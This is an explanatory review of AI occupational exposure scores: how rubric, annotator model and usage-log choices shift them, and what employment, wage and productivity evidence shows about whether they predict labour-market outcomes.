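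Individual jobs' scores can change a lot. In the fitted version, court reporters fall from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89. Scores fall most for work that involves physical constraints or live interaction, and rise most for work with documents. Mouchel and colleagues changed the rubric, the models and the prompt together, so they can't attribute a change in a job's score to any one of them. The new scores aren't necessarily better. AI transcribes speech well, so 0.21 looks low for court reporters, and nobody with experience of the jobs has checked the labels.

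The models' input also affects the scores. Without the passages, the working conditions and the instruction to split up the task, the unfitted index would have 69.0 million workers above 0.5 instead of 39.0 million.

### The choice of annotator

Even the choice of AI model used to score tasks can change the result. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three leading models the Eloundou rubric and identical tasks. Mean exposure differed by a factor of 3.6, ranging from 0.14 to 0.51 according to *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), and agreement on the labels was as low as 57%. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* gives the example of accountants, who score as highly exposed with Claude 4.5 but much less exposed with Gemini 2.5.

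Yin and colleagues then put the different ratings into the same employment analysis. At county level, the estimated effect of exposure was negative and statistically significant with one annotator's ratings but positive and insignificant with another's. The insignificant estimate is not evidence of job gains, so the conflict is between a loss and no detectable effect. This is still serious, because a study would normally use one annotator and not mention the others.

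Sources disagree about what the range of 14% to 51% measures. *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), an opinion piece by Yin for IZA World of Labor, gives it as the share of occupations with high exposure, whereas Northwestern University gives it as the share of an average job's tasks that are exposed. The second reading fits the paper's summary, which reports a 3.6-fold difference in mean exposure, because 51 divided by 14 is about 3.6.

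In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) asked nine AI models to rate 44 general work activities in each of 25 British occupation groups, and weighted the ratings by how important workers said each activity was in their own job. The share of jobs that were highly exposed, with a score above 0.5, ranged from under 0.1% to 38% depending on the model. The models' average scores were much closer together, between 0.29 and 0.46. A large part of the workforce is near the cut-off, so a model that gives slightly higher ratings can move millions of people above it.

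Rankings held up much better. The rank correlations between pairs of models were between 0.74 and 0.92. Henseke and colleagues also measured how consistently the ratings order the activities when one thing changes at a time, on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency:

| What changes | Consistency of a single rating |
|---|---|
| Random seed, same model (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.96 |
| Random seed, same model (GPT-4o) | 0.89 |
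| Wording of the prompt | 0.85 |
| Version of the model, within OpenAI | 0.84 |
| Company that made the model | 0.76 |
| Version of the model, within Google | 0.75 |

Repeating a rating with the same model is a poor test of reliability, because a researcher could get nearly the same answer five times from one Gemini model and a rather different one from its successor. Averaging the ratings from all nine models raises the consistency to 0.96, but it can't remove a mistake common to all of them. Henseke and colleagues point out that the models were probably all trained on the same articles about which jobs AI will affect.

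Some evidence suggests that the choice of annotator is a smaller problem than it looks. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* uses a different rubric, which rates how feasible it is to train AI on a task by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Its main model's occupation scores correlate with those from two other models at about 0.97. Ogut and Yin report correlations above 0.88 between the occupation scores that four models produced with the Eloundou rubric. Yet in Northwestern's article on the same four models, Yin says their rankings barely correlate. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different versions of the score. On balance, the choice of annotator seems to affect how many jobs count as exposed far more than how they rank.

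### Whose conversations are in the logs

Usage data record what people do with AI rather than what annotators imagine it could do, but they cover only people who use the product. In the figures Yin and Ogut compiled for *Who Uses AI?*, computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of US employment but 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of business traffic. Food preparation workers account for 8.8% of employment and 0.7% of conversations.

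To describe this, Yin and Ogut divide an occupation's share of the platform's conversations, $f_p(o)$, by its share of employment, $f(o)$:

$$\psi_{o,p}=\frac{f_p(o)}{f(o)}$$

For consumer use of Claude, this gives about 9.4 for computing jobs and 0.08 for food preparation. They then made ten versions of an exposure score, all using the Eloundou rubric but each using conversation shares from a different product or period. In the same employment analysis, the largest estimate was 1.9 times the smallest, and scores from Claude's consumer and business traffic gave estimates with opposite signs. Dividing each score by $\psi_{o,p}$, so that every occupation counts in proportion to its workforce, shrank the estimate by 93% for Claude and by 42% for Microsoft's Copilot, whose users more closely resemble the workforce as a whole.

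The correction may go too far. Programmers might use Claude heavily because it is especially useful for programming, in which case that use is a sign of exposure and should stay in the score. Yin and Ogut's versions are also more sensitive to volume than Anthropic's observed exposure, because they multiply the rubric score by an occupation's share of conversations, while Anthropic's measure doesn't rise with use above its minimum. But tasks in jobs where few people use Claude may never reach that minimum, and reweighting can't recover tasks that don't appear in the logs.

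The gap in exposure between high-paid and low-paid workers depends on the index. Under the original ratings, exposure in the best-paid fifth of workers is 2.8 times that in the worst-paid fifth. The ratio is 3.9 in the MIT index and rises to 4.9 when that index is fitted to Claude usage. A retraining programme that relied on the fitted version would give low-paid workers very little, partly because they seldom use Claude. Bick and colleagues also object to chat logs because the methods for classifying conversations tend to assign too many of them to generic activities found in many occupations.

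### Using 2023 ratings in 2026

The GPT-4 ratings describe what language models could do in early 2023. Lund and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, note that Eloundou and colleagues were open about such limits, but that people who use the ratings have not always repeated the warnings. Researchers still use the ratings, which are the main measure of exposure in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (November 2026), a study of working conditions.

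AI has changed a great deal in the meantime. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Completing a whole project is a much harder standard than halving the time a person needs for one task.

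Even so, the old scores have held up better than this suggests, at least as a ranking of occupations. Their rank correlation with Anthropic's observed exposure is 0.70, the same as the MIT index's. This comparison favors them because observed exposure excludes every task that the 2023 ratings put in E0. Still, much of the progress has been in computer work, which already ranked high, and remote freelance projects provide little evidence about cooks or stonemasons.

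The old ratings do badly on individual tasks. Mouchel and colleagues took the tasks that GPT-4 had rated as exposed and tested how well each index distinguished those people use Claude for from those they don't. Given one task of each kind, the 2023 ratings identify the one people use Claude for 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The new ratings do so 64% to 67% of the time. Part of the improvement comes from their finer scale, but they still reach 60% to 64% when rounded to the old one.

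If a newer model re-rates the tasks and the average goes up, AI may have improved, or the new model may simply tend to give higher ratings. Yin and colleagues warn against re-running an old rubric with a new model and treating the difference as progress in AI. Mouchel and colleagues plan to publish dated releases of their index and to re-rate a task only when the news and research passages about it change. Anyone can download the seven models they use, so the same models can do the rating each time.

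## Do exposure scores predict employment and wages, and how do forecasters use them?

Even a perfectly accurate exposure score would leave open whether a job grows or shrinks. Webb's model of automation explains why. Suppose software takes over half of an occupation's tasks. Each unit of output then needs half as much labour, but it also becomes cheaper, so customers may buy more of it. If labour was the only cost and the software is free, the price halves. Employment then changes by the factor

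$$\frac{L_1}{L_0}=\frac{1}{2}\times 2^{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Employment drops by 29% if the elasticity is 0.5, stays the same if it is 1 and rises by 41% if it is 1.5. Software that costs money makes job losses more likely. If the price falls by only a quarter, sales must still double to keep everyone employed, and that takes an elasticity of about 2.4. An exposure score helps to estimate the one half in this formula but contains nothing about $\varepsilon$.

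The effect also depends on how exposure is spread over a job's tasks. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, contrast a customer service chatbot, which affects everything a service agent does, with software that files expense reports, which frees workers to spend time on other tasks. In their model, demand for an occupation falls as the average exposure of its tasks rises, but for a given average, demand rises with the spread. If AI can do half of every task in one job, and all of five tasks but none of the other five in another, the two jobs have the same average exposure. Only the second job leaves its workers with five tasks to move into.

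Hampole and colleagues tested the model on résumés and job postings from 2010 to 2023. They identified the employees who were building AI systems at each firm, worked out what the systems were for, and compared those uses with O\*NET tasks. Because firms that adopt AI tend to be larger and to grow faster anyway, the researchers predicted each firm's adoption from the growth of AI staff at the other firms it usually hires from. An increase of one standard deviation in average exposure reduced an occupation's share of its firm's employment by about 14%, while the same increase in spread raised it by 8%.

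AI also made firms more productive, and more productive firms hired more people. Once Hampole and colleagues account for this, the most exposed occupations slightly increase their share of total employment. Food preparation loses share although its tasks have little exposure to AI, because restaurants and similar employers don't use much AI and grow more slowly than firms that do. Ranking occupations by exposure alone would predict both changes incorrectly. Their data largely predate generative AI, but *How Does AI Change Labor Demand* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) similarly separates the effects of firm-wide productivity from those of changes in tasks for generative AI in 41 countries.

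### Before ChatGPT

The clearest success for an exposure score is Webb's test of the patent method on robots and software, which covers US jobs between 1980 and 2010. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure to robots was associated with a fall of 9 to 18% in an occupation's share of employment and 8 to 14% in its wages. For software, the falls were 7 to 11% in employment share and 2 to 6% in wages.

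These large differences suggest that patents record which jobs a technology is aimed at. But Webb had three decades of data on two technologies that firms bought mainly to replace labour, so the result doesn't validate the AI version of the score, let alone the AIOE or the Eloundou score, with which Webb's has almost no correlation.

Evidence on AI itself was weaker. The AIOE correlates with demand for AI skills in job postings, which suggests that firms were adopting AI where the index was high but doesn't show what happened to the jobs. In 2022, Acemoglu, Autor, Hazell and Restrepo used SML, the AIOE and Webb's score to study vacancies. According to Hampole and colleagues' summary of the results, firms with exposed workforces advertised fewer non-AI jobs, but any effects on employment and wages across exposed occupations and industries were too small to detect. Vacancies are also an imperfect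 guide to hiring, because a firm may fill several jobs from one posting.

### Unemployment since ChatGPT

Eckhardt and Goldschlag's *AI and Jobs*, written for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, uses five exposure measures from four research papers to look for effects of AI. Its main results, published in August 2025, use the AIOE. Between 2022 and the beginning of 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.94 points among the least exposed fifth. Exposed workers were also not leaving the labour force or moving to less exposed occupations at unusual rates.

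The other measures gave broadly similar results, although two showed unemployment rising by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points more among the most exposed workers than among everyone else. These two were the GPT-4 version of the Eloundou score and a similar score from an older OpenAI model. Eckhardt and Goldschlag consider these differences very small.

Eckhardt and Goldschlag also describe how this kind of test could miss real job losses. For example, a firm might have one high-skilled and two low-skilled workers. If AI starts doing a third of the high-skilled worker's tasks, the firm could give that worker a low-skilled colleague's tasks and lay the colleague off. The person who lost a job because of AI would have a low exposure score, and the exposed worker would still be employed. Partly for this reason, Eckhardt and Goldschlag checked employment by industry and found steady growth in the industries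 with the most exposed workers.

Writing for Brookings in October 2025, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab reported that the shares of workers in high-, medium- and low-exposure jobs had hardly changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. A Budget Lab analysis a year later still found no clear signal in employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

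Anthropic's March 2026 study of observed exposure compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among the 30% who had no exposure. The gap had barely changed since ChatGPT came out. The study could detect a difference of about one percentage point, which is enough to rule out a white-collar version of the Great Recession, in which unemployment among exposed workers would double from 3% to 6%. It could not have detected an effect as small as the one Eckhardt and Goldschlag found using the two model-rated measures.

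More recent work does find a difference. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a November commentary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reports that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. People in those occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing or leaving their jobs any faster. *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026), from the Richmond Fed, also reports that job-finding rates have fallen more in highly exposed occupations, most steeply for exposed workers with stable employment histories.

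That group is too small to explain the national rise in unemployment. In *Aggregate or Structural* (2026), Borovičková and Macaluso attribute roughly half of the fall in the job-finding rate since mid-2023 to less exposed workers, and call AI exposure an important but not dominant factor. Similarly, Equitable Growth notes that unemployment insurance claims in California rose among highly exposed workers who were also highly educated or who worked in San Francisco or in the technology sector, although other economic changes could account for this too.

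### Workers aged 22 to 25

The strongest evidence that exposure scores identify jobs in trouble concerns early-career workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They first published the study in August 2025, and the August 2026 version follows employment through June 2026.

They divide occupations into fifths by GPT-4's beta. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Since $0.89/1.10\approx 0.81$, young people's employment in the exposed jobs was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment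 in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for all workers in the data.

Firms did this by hiring fewer young people, since separations did not rise. The unemployment studies could easily miss such a change because surveys assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job has no exposure score. Anthropic used a national survey to look at hiring directly and found that the rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds started jobs in highly exposed occupations had dropped by 14% compared with 2022. The estimate is only just statistically significant, and there was no drop for workers over 25.

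The result remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and it doesn't depend on the Eloundou rubric. They repeated the analysis with SML, the AIOE, its language and image versions, and Microsoft's applicability score. On every measure, young people's employment fell by 10 to 13% in the most exposed fifth and grew in the least exposed fifths. The three AIOE versions are nearly the same index, but SML ranks jobs quite differently, so the SML result is stronger evidence.

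The table gives the estimated change in young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. Each row controls for a different characteristic of the occupation, of which education is the hardest to account for.

| Control | Firms present since 2018 | Firms present since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | -17.9 (3.6) | -19.3 (3.3) |
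| Sensitivity to interest rates | -17.8 (4.1) | -17.4 (3.8) |
| Working from home | -15.2 (4.6) | -18.5 (4.7) |
| Share of college graduates | -9.1 (5.3) | -5.9 (7.5) |
| All three | -8.0 (5.7) | -5.1 (7.5) |

Controlling for the share of graduates cuts the estimate by half or more, and for firms present since 2021 it is no longer distinguishable from zero. Rai raised the same problem about cognitive content. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so the data contain few pairs of jobs that need the same education but differ greatly in exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the control as the ends of a range. If AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, the control removes part of AI's effect. If something else hurt young graduates, such as the disruption of their schooling in the pandemic, the control correctly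 removes that effect. But harm specific to graduates can't fully explain the result, because exposed occupations also did worse among those that employ few graduates.

The decline also began before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, then started falling in mid-2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. It has since fallen about 30 points. It was back to its 2018 and 2019 level by late 2022 and is now about 17 points below it, so a return to normal explains only part of the fall.

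ADP's clients are not typical employers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll data but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, where the confidence interval includes zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as descriptive facts rather than estimates of AI's causal effect.

Their best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. They put three measures from Claude's logs into one regression: how much people use Claude for an occupation's tasks, how often they hand the task over, and how often they use it for assistance. A one-standard-deviation increase in handing over tasks was associated with a fall of about 10% in young people's employment, while the other two measures had no significant relationship with it. Higher interest rates or a glut of graduates would not obviously produce that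 pattern. The result also suggests that indexes that treat helping and replacing workers alike, as most do, omit the best predictor of employment.

Studies of new graduates reach conflicting conclusions. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment from June to August 2026, when most graduates enter the job market, either compared with previous summers or relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the conclusion.

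The Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) ranks graduates by how exposed their college major is to AI, and reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% for the most exposed. Part of the loss in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors. These losses may not show up clearly in the unemployment rate for all graduates, because a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop is not unemployed, and a fall among the most exposed majors may be hard to see in an average. The Dallas Fed's *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (Smith 2026) also finds evidence that generative AI has reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people.

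### Wages

Pay has changed much less than young people's employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay trends between more and less exposed jobs, for either young or older workers. Base pay excludes bonuses, overtime and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations, so the data could miss some of the adjustment.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, found the reverse. In data on 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, real wages grew more slowly where people use Claude more, and employment showed no detectable effect. The paper covers workers of all ages, which would hide a fall in employment confined to the youngest.

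The raw wage gap between the jobs most and least exposed on the AIOE has widened slightly. In figures from *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), average log hourly wages in the most exposed quarter of jobs were 0.652 above those in the least exposed quarter between January 2018 and October 2022, and 0.687 above them from November 2022 to June 2026. This means that exposed workers went from earning about 92% more to about 99% more. Some of the increase may come from how the survey records high pay, because the share of exposed workers whose pay was above its ceiling fell from 12.4% to 10.4%. These averages show no sign of a collapse in exposed workers' pay.

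### From scores to forecasts

In 2019, Webb projected that AI would reduce the ratio of high to low wages by 4% or 9%, depending on the assumptions. High-paid jobs are more exposed to AI than low-paid ones on Webb's index, so the wage gap should narrow if AI pushes wages down as robots and software did. The gap between exposed and unexposed jobs on the AIOE has so far widened slightly, though that is a different index and three and a half years is short compared with Webb's thirty. The forecast depends heavily on AI replacing skilled workers rather than making them more productive.

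Daron Acemoglu used exposure to forecast productivity. The 2024 estimate multiplies the share of tasks exposed to AI, the share of those that firms could profitably automate within ten years, and the average cost saving on each:

$$0.20\times 0.23\times 0.144\approx 0.0066$$

The result is a productivity gain of about 0.66% over a decade. The multiplication relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, under which a cost saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity in proportion to that part's size.

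Any error in the exposure score changes the forecast in proportion. Replacing 0.20 with the lowest and highest means that Yin and colleagues got from different AI models, 0.14 and 0.51, gives gains of 0.46% and 1.7%. The share of profitable tasks matters just as much, and better and cheaper models have probably raised it since 2024. If that share were one half instead of 23%, the forecast would be 1.4%.

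Even if firms could profitably automate every exposed task, the gain would be only 2.9%. Forecasters who predict much larger gains must therefore assume more exposed tasks, bigger savings or something outside the formula, such as new products or faster scientific research. The formula counts only savings on existing work, so it omits new kinds of work, which have been a source of growth. Brookings notes that new occupations added to employment in earlier waves of technology, particularly where inventions helped workers instead of replacing them.

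The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that about 40% of jobs worldwide were exposed to AI, including many that AI might make more productive. It tried to separate helping from replacing by adjusting the AIOE for complementarity, meaning how likely AI is to support the worker in a given job. A judge and a telemarketer may both have high exposure, but society is much less likely to let a machine make a judge's decisions. The AIOE alone doesn't make this distinction, and the payroll results on how people use Claude suggest that the distinction matters. But the adjustment relies on a judgement about which work people will want to keep in human hands, which may change as AI improves.

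The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment growth for every US occupation, most recently for 2024 to 2034. Anthropic found that projected growth is 0.6 percentage points lower for every additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure. The Eloundou score alone shows no such relationship. Some of the link with observed exposure comes from who uses Claude, since it shrank by 45% when Yin and Ogut weighted occupations by their workforce instead of their share of conversations.

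Agreement with these projections is also a weak test, because they are forecasts themselves. Anthropic notes that the government's past projections usually got the direction right but improved little on extending existing trends. An earlier measure of how easily firms could move jobs abroad classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable, but a decade later most of those occupations had kept growing.
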